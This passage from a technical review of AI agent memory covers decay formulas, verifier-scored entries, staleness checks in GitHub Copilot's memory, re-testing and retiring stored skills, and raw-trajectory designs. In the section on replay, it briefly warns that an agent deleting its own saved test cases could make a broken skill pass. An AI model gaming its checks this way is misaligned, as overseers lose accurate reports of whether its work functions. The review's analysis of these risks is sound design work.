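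Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, set the decay rate by type of fact. Each fact starts with a weight of 1, which falls to e^(−λn) after n turns of conversation. The rate λ is 0 for facts about who the user is, 0.05 for facts about what the user is currently doing, and 0.69 for passing states. The program moves a fact from working memory to an archive once its weight drops below 0.1, which takes four turns for a passing state and 46 for a fact about current activity. Whenever a search returns a fact, the program resets its weight to 1 and lowers its rate by about 14%. After ten retrievals, a fact about current activity stays in working memory for 206 turns without another retrieval.

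Other systems renew entries differently. *FadeMem* (2026) restores part of an entry's lost strength at each access, but restores less if the agent has used the entry often in recent days. Lam and colleagues describe a formula that counts time from the last successful retrieval. *Zengram-Lite* (2026) uses three separate operations. One raises a fact's confidence when the agent sees or validates it again, another lowers it when the fact turns out to be wrong, and the third reduces the importance of untouched facts.

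Many formulas for decay exist, but there is limited evidence that decay improves an agent's work. The system built by Edogun and colleagues correctly answered 63.4% of 1,985 questions about long conversations, compared with 61.4% for a search of the transcripts, a difference that could be due to chance. Its clearest advantage was on questions about time, because it converts phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when it stores a fact. By default, its ranking ignores the decay weights and it searches the archive for every question, so decay had little opportunity to change an answer.

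*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Its system estimates how quickly each memory will go out of date, and removing the decay cut the system's score on one benchmark by a factor of 5.7. But its advantage over other systems shrank with stronger models, and the other systems did better on tasks that involve consolidating facts.

### Keeping the verifier's verdict

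These formulas mostly ignore how good the evidence for an entry was. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores that information with the entry. After each task, a verifier model reads the trajectory, the final answer and whatever results the agent could see, such as test output. It gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions worked, and whether the experience is likely to generalise.

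MemGuard scores each of four criteria by weighting the possible scores by the probabilities that the verifier assigns to them. If the verifier gives 60% to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the criterion's score on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.875. The entry's reward is the average over the four criteria. If the average is near the middle of the scale or the criteria disagree, the verifier may read the trajectory twice more, once to look at the evidence and once to look for risks. An entry becomes active only with a reward of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60. MemGuard rejects the others, holds them as provisional, or stores them as warnings about what to avoid.

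MemGuard keeps the scores that an ordinary write gate would discard after deciding whether to store an entry. It records the reward, the confidence, the verdict (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of verification. In later searches, a good score and successful reuse raise an entry's rank, while staleness, conflicts with other entries and doubts about the verdict lower it. MemGuard also uses this information to help choose between conflicting entries and decide which entries to archive when memory is full.

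Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard on four benchmarks with four models, and it had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. It beat ReasoningBank by 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks and by up to 7.9 points on WebArena. It also beat a version that used the verifier only to decide which entries to store. On WebArena, that gap was 6.4 points with one model and 1.1 to 1.6 points with the other three. MemGuard used 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than an agent with no memory, but fewer tokens than the other memory systems because its agents finished in fewer steps.

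Wang and colleagues compared almost 52,000 of the verifier's decisions with the benchmarks' own results and found a false-positive rate of 9.3%. Their experiments provide little evidence about how entries age. A version that stored only the verdict and the confidence scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower in four settings, so the reward and the time of verification together added little. The verifier judges each trajectory when it is fresh and doesn't go back to the website or codebase later, so the stored time shows how old the verdict is but not whether the entry is still correct.

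### When a check pays

Going back to the source costs something, and whether it is worth doing depends on what a false entry would cost. Suppose that entries of a certain kind become false at a constant rate r. The share still true after time t is e^(−rt), so an entry that was true at its last check has become false with probability 1 − e^(−rt). Let L be the loss from acting on a false entry, compared with knowing that it was false, and let c be the cost of a check. If the check is reliable, the agent should make it when

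(1 − e^(−rt)) × L > c.

Solving for t gives the time after which a check is due, t* = −ln(1 − c/L)/r. If c is small relative to the loss L, t* is roughly c/(rL).

Say a coding agent has stored the command that runs a project's tests, and such commands go out of date at a rate of 0.01 per day, so that half are wrong after 69 days. Checking means reading the build file, which takes a minute. Acting on an outdated command wastes 40 minutes. After ten days the chance that the command has changed is 9.5%, and the expected loss is 3.8 minutes, nearly four times the cost of the check. The check was already due after two and a half days. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the loss:

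| Loss from acting on a false entry | When a one-minute check is due |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | Never |
| 2 minutes (the command fails at once with a clear error) | After 69 days |
| 40 minutes | After 2.5 days |
| 8 hours | After 5 hours |

A single lifetime for all entries works poorly. At the same rate, about a quarter of entries are false after 28 days, so deleting everything of that age removes about three true entries for each false one. Before then, the agent may have relied for weeks on an entry it should have checked every morning.

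The calculation assumes that the entry was true at its last check. If a share q of entries were false from the start, the probability that an entry is false is 1 − (1 − q)e^(−rt). A check can then be worthwhile even on a new entry, if it tests the claim itself and not only whether the source has changed.

The rate r is also hard to know, but an agent can sometimes avoid estimating it if the source announces its changes. Wu proposes that a server attach a version stamp to any fix it suggests after rejecting a request. The agent stores the stamp with the fix. Later responses carry the current versions, and the agent's program deletes the fix if they differ from the stamp. Tether's rule about higher versions is a cruder use of the same idea.

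The stamps have to be precise. When a stamp covered a whole table of data, a change to one row also discarded stored fixes that still worked, and the share of first attempts that succeeded after a change fell to zero with five of the seven models. Keeping the right fixes didn't guarantee that the agent used them. Given identical server responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the stored fix on its first try every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time because it usually did not add fields that the original request lacked. Much of what agents store about people and projects comes from sources without such stamps, so those memories still need an expiry time or a check before use.

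### GitHub Copilot's memory

Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, combines both in its memory. Its agents store facts about a codebase along with citations to the lines of code that support them. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a proposed change notices that the developer has updated the same version number in three files. The agent stores the rule that the three must match, the file and line number of each, and a sentence on what goes wrong if they don't.

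When a new session starts, the program adds the codebase's most recent entries to the prompt and tells the agent to look up the cited lines before applying any entry. If the code contradicts an entry, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited lines support the entry and it is useful, the prompt encourages the agent to store it again, which refreshes its date. GitHub had considered a background service to resolve conflicts and remove stale entries, but expected it to be complex and to need many model calls. Looking up a citation takes a few file reads, so c in the formula is small enough that checking every entry before use is sensible.

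Copilot's memories also expire. When GitHub opened the memory feature to all paying users, it said that entries lasted 28 days. Its current documentation says that an entry is deleted if it goes unused for 28 days, and that the count may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. A fact that agents need every week could therefore stay indefinitely. Users' personal preferences get a weaker check. Their citations may be quotations from the user, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether they still apply.

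GitHub claimed in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (March 2026) that because of this validation "stale or inaccurate context is never used". The engineering account does not support a claim this strong, because it describes an instruction to the agent but no mechanism that would block an unchecked entry.

To test the checks, GitHub planted facts that contradicted the code and gave them citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in all test cases, but doesn't say how many there were. Looking up a citation is most likely to catch errors of this kind. A fact that has become incomplete would be harder to notice. For example, if a developer adds a fourth file containing the version number, the three cited lines still agree and the entry passes.

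GitHub also ran A/B tests in which some developers had the memory and others didn't. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. For the code-review agent, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub calls both differences highly significant, but these are the company's own figures on its own product. The tests also didn't include an unchecked memory, which might have done just as well, so they don't show how much the checks contribute.

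### Which entries agents choose to check

Copilot's agents can check every entry they use. An agent with hundreds of entries and slower sources has to choose which to check, and Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied how sixteen models choose. In the main scenario, a model plays an agent that has inherited six one-line notes about a business and can look up the original records behind only two. One note warns that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and that nobody should use it again. A newer record has since withdrawn that finding, but the note still contains the warning. Looking up the note's source also returns the newer record. After the agent has chosen which records to look up, a competitor cuts prices, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do.

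In two runs with six models, the agents looked up the source of the warning in 20% and 23% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed only the warning from the note, they looked it up in 67% and 73%. Agents apparently see less need to check a note that reads like a settled rule. They followed the outdated warning in about three-quarters of episodes. Agents that had seen the newer record nearly always acted on it. In the first run, all 32 did, compared with 2 of the 118 that hadn't seen it.

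Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two lookups with a lookup of the warning's source. Decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. On ten further models they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. In the first run, the same replacement made almost no difference when the warning was still true. The value of this check is therefore roughly 74 points multiplied by the probability that the warning is out of date, which Nakayashiki doesn't estimate. The experimenter also knew which note mattered, so the gains show what an agent could achieve by choosing the right note to check.

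Showing the agents the date of the latest record behind each note didn't measurably improve their choices. Three of the notes had newer records, and the agents couldn't tell from the dates which change was important. When one added sentence told the agents to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an action they are considering, decisions in line with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

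That fits the formula, because a mistaken prohibition on the action under discussion has a large L. The test favoured the instruction, though, because the stale note was the one restricting the tempting action. An agent following the instruction could use all its lookups on prohibitions that still hold and miss a stale fact of another kind. The problem also shrinks when agents can check more notes. With four lookups for six notes, the agents found the source of the warning in 89% of episodes without help.

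### Age, disuse and popular errors

The strongest objection to decay is that an old entry may still be true. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, gives the example of a cancer patient whose record includes a genetic mutation found in 2021 and a scan from 2023. The mutation is still present and still matters for treatment, but the scan is out of date because the disease has progressed. A single decay rate gives the mutation less weight than the scan because the mutation was recorded earlier.

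Karhade tested decay on the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and on 1,163 simulated patient records. Using one decay rate for all facts did 18 times worse than ignoring time altogether. Using a separate rate for each kind of fact, learned from how often such facts are observed and how much their values change, did better than ignoring time. This result fits the decision by Edogun and colleagues to exempt facts about who the user is.

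Karhade's data are also evidence against the constant rate r. In every group of Wikipedia facts, and in every group of medical facts except chemotherapy drugs, facts that had lasted a long time were less likely to change. Suppose the share of facts still true after t days is e^(−(t/τ)^κ), where κ below 1 means that facts become less likely to change as they age. With τ at 100 days and κ at 0.5, a new fact has a 27% chance of changing within the next ten days, while one that has held for 200 days has a 3.4% chance. A constant rate would give both the same chance. An agent facing facts like these should check new entries often and well-established ones seldom, whereas decay by age alone does the opposite.

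Disuse is also a poor sign that an entry is false. An agent may need its notes on closing the annual accounts, or on restoring a failed database from backup, only once a year. A rule that deletes anything unused for 28 days would remove them each time before they were needed again. This does little harm if the agent can find the information again in a file, but a lot if it learned the lesson from a failure that it will now repeat. Moving unused entries to an archive avoids that loss, as long as a later search can still find them.

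Renewing entries on use has the opposite fault, because it can preserve false entries that are retrieved often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends updating an entry's date whenever the agent retrieves and uses it, so that frequently used entries stay fresh regardless of age. But frequent use shows only that an entry keeps matching the agent's tasks. Under the rule used by Edogun and colleagues, a false entry about current activity that comes up every 40 turns never drops below a weight of 0.13, so it never reaches the threshold of 0.1. Each retrieval also slows the entry's later decay. The program renews every fact that a search returns, even if the agent didn't rely on it. Such a system would have repeatedly renewed Agent 7's false rule about stacking blocks, because the agent kept building towers.

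Copilot's approach is safer because the clock restarts only after a successful check. But looking up a citation wouldn't have exposed Agent 7's rule, which had no lines of code to cite and could be tested only by trying to stack blocks with Place.

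## Re-testing and retiring stored skills

Stored skills also have to be checked by running them. A skill is in effect a small piece of software, and it can stop working even if its text hasn't changed, because a website moves a button, a library renames a function, or a company replaces the tool the skill calls. The underlying model can change too, and a skill that helped an older model may add nothing to a newer one.

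Software testers know the problem from recorded web tests, which break mostly because page elements have moved, even though the site still does everything it did before. Agent developers have been slower to respond. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that current systems largely lack a way to detect such decay before it causes failures.

### Changing the environment under a skill library

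In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) had agents learn skills on one version of a website and then do the same tasks on another version or theme. They used GitLab (code hosting), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing), and checked by hand that all 355 tasks remained possible. In some runs they added pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three models. Agent Workflow Memory stores written workflows, and the other three methods store skills that the agent can call.

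| Method | Original site | New version | Original site with pop-ups | New version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 9.7 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.1 |

These falls are large, but stale skills probably explain only part of them. The comparison has no agent without skills, so the effect of broken skills can't be separated from the effect of a site that is harder to use. On the new version, ASI called a stored skill only 0.10 times per task, and about 14% of those calls failed. This amounts to one or two failed calls per hundred tasks, while its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The rest of the fall must come from the agent calling its skills less often (it called them 0.18 times per task on the original site) or from the new version itself. Most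 of the damage from the pop-ups also appeared on the original site, where no skill was out of date.

Chen and colleagues then froze ASI's library and changed only how the agent chose its next action. The agent proposed a few candidate actions, checked them against the current page and ranked them. Average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%, but only from 42.8% to 43.3% on the new version without other disturbances. Choosing actions more carefully helps an agent get past a pop-up but does little to update an old skill.

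*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of upkeep more directly. It simulated company services in 42 domains and changed their tools over six versions by renaming, splitting or merging them. Some old tools remained beside their replacements and others disappeared, but everything a user might ask for stayed possible. Three skill libraries started with the same skills. One was never changed, another was rebuilt from scratch at each version, and the third kept its skills and received only local edits.

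| Upkeep | Success with DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Upkeep tokens per task | Success with GPT-5.5 (%) | Upkeep tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 0 | 39.6 | 0 |
| Rebuilt | 34.6 | 1.27 million | 39.0 | 1.45 million |
| Edited | 36.8 | 0.77 million | 40.8 | 1.01 million |

Editing restored 2.9 points with one model and 1.2 with the other, a small gain for a million tokens per task. With GPT-5.5, rebuilding did slightly worse than doing nothing, presumably because it threw away skills that still worked. But unmaintained skills can also leave an agent worse off than having none. Qiao and colleagues tested four existing skill-learning methods, and one of them, AutoSkill, started ahead of an agent without skills but fell below it at the third and fifth versions.

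Experiments like these are still rare. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found that benchmarks often report only an agent's final performance, not how its skill library changed.

### What should trigger a re-test

The simplest way to trigger re-tests is on a schedule. The calculation that sets how often to check a memory entry can also set how often to re-test a skill. But a schedule isn't tied to changes that might break the skill. If an update breaks a skill the day after a monthly re-test, the skill could stay in use for 29 days before the next test.

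Using a skill's failures as the trigger takes less computation, since the agent is running the skill anyway. This catches a stale skill that produces an error, but misses one that runs and does the wrong thing, such as leaving out a field that a form now needs. A task may also fail for reasons unrelated to the skills the agent used.

A version change is often the best trigger for re-testing a skill because it comes before the skill fails. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared each of 105 releases of 57 open-source projects with a set of skills written for the previous release. Every release made some of the skill text wrong, with a median of 92 lines affected. This shows that a release can make many lines wrong while the skills still load normally and the agent gets no warning. It doesn't show how often an ordinary release breaks a skill, because they chose releases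 that were likely to matter.

Re-testing a skill after every change would waste a lot of effort, since most changes don't affect it. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a changed version number matters in a list of required packages but not in a comment. Their system, SkillGuard, uses a model to separate the links, versions and settings a skill relies on from those it only mentions, then checks the first group against package registries and live web addresses. Probes that skipped this step raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases designed to provoke them.

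SkillGuard misses many changes. Given a list of known changes, it caught 76% with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. On 49 real skills, with no such list, it flagged 12 of the 22 that had gone stale. It also flagged two that the researchers had labelled as current but later decided were stale. Changes in behaviour are the hardest for it to detect, because the address and version number can stay the same. Watching for version changes is therefore a good way to choose which skills to re-test first, but the rest still need occasional re-testing.

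*When Skills Fail to Compose* suggests re-testing the skills trained alongside one that has been replaced, because skills that work alone can interfere with one another.

### Replay, repair, rollback and quarantine

Replay means running a skill again on cases it handled before. The program has to store some of those cases with the skill, each with its starting state, the request, the verifier that decided the result, and the tool versions. FGSE, the method for testing lessons before storing them, already keeps its test cases this way. The replay should run on a copy of the system, because otherwise the agent may repeat real actions, such as placing old orders again.

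Suppose an agent has a skill that exports a monthly sales report from a shop's administration site, with ten saved test cases. After the site is updated, all ten cases fail. The program quarantines the skill, keeping it in storage but excluding it from search results. A model then reads the error messages, finds that the report menu has moved, and edits the skill. If all ten cases now pass, the program stores the edited skill as version 2 and returns it to search results.

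A week later the agent edits the skill again to include refunds, and three of the ten cases fail. This time the program should roll back to version 2, because the edit caused the failure. Rolling back would not have helped after the site update, since the earlier version was written for a menu that no longer exists. A program can usually distinguish the two situations if it records the tool versions with each replay.

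Qiao and colleagues use a form of quarantine in their system, Steward. It records which tools each skill needs, marks a skill inactive when one of them disappears, and reactivates the skill if the tool comes back. This adds almost no overhead, but it can't detect when a tool's behavior changes and its name stays the same.

Models can't yet reliably repair outdated skills. Duan and colleagues gave six agents the old skills and the full list of code changes in the release, and asked them to update the skills. The score combined the share of stale lines that the agent revised or removed with the share of its changes that were needed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7% and the worst 29.9%. MiniMax-M2.5 revised or removed only 23% of the stale lines. GPT-5.4 revised or removed 75%, but on average 44% of the old lines it changed didn't need changing. On the 20 hardest releases,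 telling the agents which files to correct raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file is only part of the difficulty.

Models repair stale skills more often when they have more precise information about the fault. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a model repaired 10% of skills in one round when told only that they were stale, 60% when given a plain description of the change, and 78% when given SkillGuard's record of the failed assumption. The difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which does not guarantee that the skill works. Even by that standard, the model repaired none of the three skills affected by a new login method, because such a change alters the procedure as well as a value.

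Neither group ran the repaired skills on real tasks, so their results don't show how much performance a repair recovers, but they are a good reason to replay a skill after every repair. The replay should also cover tasks where the agent uses the skill together with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found that a skill retrained to work better in combination largely lost its original function.

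Some upkeep needs almost no model calls. *SkillOps* (2026) describes fixed rules that restore a missing file from a duplicate skill, copy a checklist from a similar one, merge duplicates, and retire the less useful copy. The tests used deliberately planted faults, and several rules work only when the library holds a healthy copy.

If repair fails, the agent may be able to manage without the skill. Duan and colleagues compared an agent that had only the skills with one that had only the project's source code, on ten tasks. The two agents' work was almost equal in quality (8.68 and 8.64 out of 10), but the agent reading the code used about five times as many tokens. Where the original source is available, losing a skill may therefore increase token use more than it lowers quality.

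### Why a small gain is ambiguous

A skill can pass every replay and still be worth removing, because the agent would have succeeded without it. To check this, a program can run the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill. The gain is the average score with the skill minus the average score without it, and several published methods retire a skill when its gain is close to zero.

*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a skill can have zero gain for two different reasons. If the model already knows what the skill teaches, it succeeds with or without the skill, and the program should retire it. If the model can't do the task and the skill doesn't help, it fails either way, and the program should repair the skill or keep it for a model that can use it. Both cases are common. The paper cites a study by Han and others of 49 software skills, 39 of which produced no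 gain. For 24 of these, the agent passed every test with or without the skill, and for the other 15 it failed some tests at the same rate either way.

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues drew skills from a public collection and had a model write one task for each. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task three times with the skill and three times without. The researchers called a skill internalized if the scores with and without it were both at least 0.7, and uncovered if both were below 0.4.

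A model may score high without the skill because the task is easy, rather than because it knows the skill's content. Wang and colleagues therefore trust a high score only if at least one of three other models gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same task, which is evidence that the task requires something the skill supplies. Of the tasks that Qwen3.6-27B passed comfortably on its own (U of at least 0.8), only 53% met this condition, so nearly half of the apparent knowledge could have come from easy tasks. The check also rejects a good task if all the other models already know the skill, so Wang and colleagues suggest including a weaker model among them.

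They then compared two rules on the 844 skills that passed the check. A published rule retires a skill when the gain is between −0.1 and 0.1. Their rule retires a skill when U is at least 0.8, regardless of the gain. They repeated the comparison with each of the four models as the one that would use the skills.

| Model | Uncovered skills retired by the gain rule (%) | Internalized skills retired by the gain rule (%) | Internalized skills retired by the U rule (%) |
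|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.5 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.8 | 57.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4 | 62.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.9 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

The gain rule removed more than half of the uncovered skills with every model. The U rule removed none, but only because an uncovered skill has a low U by definition. A fairer test uses one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to judge that decision. In that test, the gain rule retired 45% of the uncovered skills and the U rule 14%, though these figures are based on only 29 decisions.

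Adding a minimum score of 0.7 with the skill to the gain rule is a smaller change that works just as well. The rule then retires 7% of uncovered skills in the fairer test, and its decisions are about as stable from task to task as those of the U rule. It also keeps skills that still help, whereas the U rule would retire a skill that lifts the score from 0.85 to 1. Retiring such a skill may suit a public collection that serves many users, but an agent maintaining its own library has no reason to give up that improvement.

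Verdicts also depend on the model. For any two of the four models, 14% to 23% of skills got opposite verdicts, compared with 5% to 9% when the same model ran again. Between 19% and 32% of the skills that a rule retired for one model still worked for another. A library that serves several models should therefore retire skills separately for each one, and a change of model should trigger a re-test.

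Wrong retirements may not do much harm. On SkillsBench, a set of 81 usable tasks supplied with skills, the gain rule retired 31 skills, and for 28 of them no run had fully passed its test with or without the skill. Deleting all 31 lowered the average score by 0.6 points, and deleting the 18 that the U rule chose raised it by 0.2. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect the loss of useful skills. The gain rule's mistakes may matter less on these tasks because deleting a skill that doesn't help the current model does little harm to its performance.

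### How many runs a comparison takes

An agent's success varies from run to run, so a fair comparison needs many runs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates with and without the skill, and p̄ their average. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, each condition needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

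For 90% against 70%, this is (1.109 + 0.461)²/0.04, or 62 runs with the skill and 62 without. Smaller differences need far more.

| Success rates compared | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 |

Testing a library of 100 skills would take 12,400 runs to find differences of 20 points. Ten runs with a skill and ten without would miss a difference that large about four times in five, so finding no significant difference is poor evidence that the skill can be retired. To justify retirement, the test has to show that any benefit is small. If the agent's true success rate is 90% with or without the skill, showing that the skill adds less than 10 points takes about 112 runs per condition.

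The runs should also cover different tasks, because even 62 runs of a single task would give little evidence about the skill as a whole. Wang and colleagues found that the score without the skill was very consistent when the model repeated the same task (a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but much less so across different tasks for the same skill (0.41). They estimate that one run on each of three tasks misclassifies 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for three runs on one task.

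Complete breakage takes far fewer runs to detect. If a skill still succeeded 90% of the time, it would have only a one in a thousand chance of failing three runs in a row. So it makes sense to replay a few cases after every relevant change, and to save the full comparison for skills that the agent uses often or that take up a lot of its context.

### Whether replay preserves old habits

The main objection to replay is that old cases reward behaviour suited to the old environment. Suppose the shop's site adds a button that exports the sales report in one step. The stored skill still clicks through five pages and passes all ten cases, so nothing prompts the agent to change it. If the saved cases check that the agent opened those pages, a skill that used the button would fail.

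Δτ-Bench compared frozen, rebuilt and edited skill libraries on tasks where a new tool had just made a shorter route possible. Qiao and colleagues scored an agent 100 for succeeding by the shortest route, less for succeeding by a longer one, and 0 for failing. With GPT-5.5, the frozen library averaged 25.7, the rebuilt one 27.6 and the edited one 29.1. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the averages were 18.0, 17.6 and 20.8. These averages combine failures and detours, but they suggest that editing a library helps an agent find better routes and that rebuilding it from nothing does not do so reliably.

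One answer is to test only the result and let the agent choose its steps. Qiao and colleagues count a task as done if the database ends up with the required changes, whichever tools the agent used. Wang and colleagues excluded two SkillsBench tasks whose tests checked that the agent had followed the skill's procedure. But a test of results alone would still pass the five-page export, so the program should also record how many steps or tokens each run takes. Occasional runs without the skill then have a second use, because if the agent finishes in fewer steps without it, the skill is probably out of date even though it still works.

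The saved test cases need upkeep too. Each can be labeled with the version it came from, and recent tasks can replace cases for situations that no longer arise. The agent shouldn't make these replacements itself, because deleting a case is the easiest way to make a broken skill pass. A safer rule is to remove a case only when evidence other than the skill's failure, such as release notes or a person's confirmation, shows that the old result is no longer wanted.

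## Keeping raw records instead of lessons

Testing, expiry and re-testing are safeguards for agents that store general rules, some of them bad. A more radical proposal is for the agent to store only the trajectory and outcome of each attempt, and no rules. When a similar task comes up, a model writes advice from those records, and the program discards the advice when the task ends.

When a task ends, nobody knows which of its details will matter later, which is one argument for keeping raw records. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. From the same stored attempt, a model drew advice about heating the object first when the new task was to put a hot potato in the fridge, and advice about checking the destination when the task was to put a newspaper on the sofa. A lesson written in advance would probably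 have kept one of these and dropped the other. The program also deletes the advice after one task, which limits the damage from a bad inference.

### Error reproduction

*More Memory, Worse Agents* adds a second argument, that a bad lesson can return after someone deletes it, which the paper calls error reproduction. Suppose a coding agent has stored a false lesson that a project's tests fail unless it first deletes the build folder. For a month it deletes the folder before every test run, and the tests pass. A developer then removes the lesson. The next time a model summarises recent attempts, every successful one begins with deleting the folder, so the model writes the lesson again.

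The chance that one round of lesson-writing stores a bad lesson in this way is

q × α × η,

where q is the probability that the model reads at least one trajectory made with a bad lesson in view, α is the probability that the new lesson is then bad, and η is the probability that the program stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance is 18% per round. A write gate lowers η, and excluding the affected trajectories lowers q. Storing no lessons makes η zero.

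The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons in practice is weak. The researchers flagged a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it did not. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from trajectories where the agent had a flagged lesson in view were flagged more often than other lessons, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a sound lesson about difficult tasks would also be flagged, because the agent retrieves it when the task is hard. Later lessons drawn from the same tasks would be flagged for the same reason. The paper gives no group sizes and describes the result as an association. A direct test would plant a false lesson, delete it, and count how often new lessons repeat it.

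There is better evidence for a more direct way that old lessons distort new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 update its lessons after every example in a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. They then restricted what the model could see or do during each update.

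| Form of memory | Accuracy after 400 updates (%) |
|---|---|
| Lessons the model can rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons it can only add to, with old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Lessons it can add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0 |
| Lessons it can only add to, with old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Raw trajectories, no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy rose by 20 points when the model wrote new lessons without seeing the old ones, so earlier lessons were biasing later ones. This bias came from reading the old lessons, whereas error reproduction works through the agent's behaviour. Even the lessons written without seeing the old ones did worse than the raw records.

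Much of the harm came from updating lessons frequently, though advocates of raw records tend to blame lessons in general. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 drew lessons from correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve. When it processed all 19 together, it still solved them all. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only ten of them by the tenth round.

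### How Anti-Persistence works

Anti-Persistence, the design that *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposed in October 2026, keeps two stores. One holds trajectories with their outcomes. The other is a log of how the agent used its records on each past task and whether it succeeded. For each new task, the program chooses among four modes:

- **None** shows the agent up to five relevant trajectories, with no advice.
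- **Imitation** has a model extract reusable action patterns from up to five successes.
- **Strategic** has a model turn up to five successes into a plan.
- **Corrective** has a model write warnings from up to five failures, with one success for contrast if there is one.

To choose, the program finds the ten logged tasks most similar to the new one and scores each mode:

weight = similarity × γ^age

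reward = outcome − λ × extra model calls

score = weighted average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and age is the number of log entries separating an attempt from the newest of the ten. N is the number of attempts found, and n is the number that used the given mode. The last term favours modes with few attempts, so that one early failure doesn't rule a mode out. With the default γ of 0.998, an entry's weight halves after about 346 newer entries. The program also picks a mode at random 10% of the time, and it uses the best mode overall when the logged tasks are too unlike the new one.

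The paper uses an invented task as an example, heating an egg and putting it on the dining table, with λ set to 0.2 and c to 0.5.

| Mode | Attempts | Weighted success | After cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.19 |

The program picks the corrective mode, and a model reads three failures. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched the cupboards for a microwave that the opening description had listed. The model writes a warning about each, and the agent finishes the egg task in six steps. The program then stores the trajectory, logs a reward of 0.8 for the corrective mode, and deletes the warnings.

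### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested the design on ALFWorld, on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted unseen tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the percentage of these unseen tasks that each agent completed, averaged over three runs.

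| Model and benchmark | Trajectories only | Lessons only | Both | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
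| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
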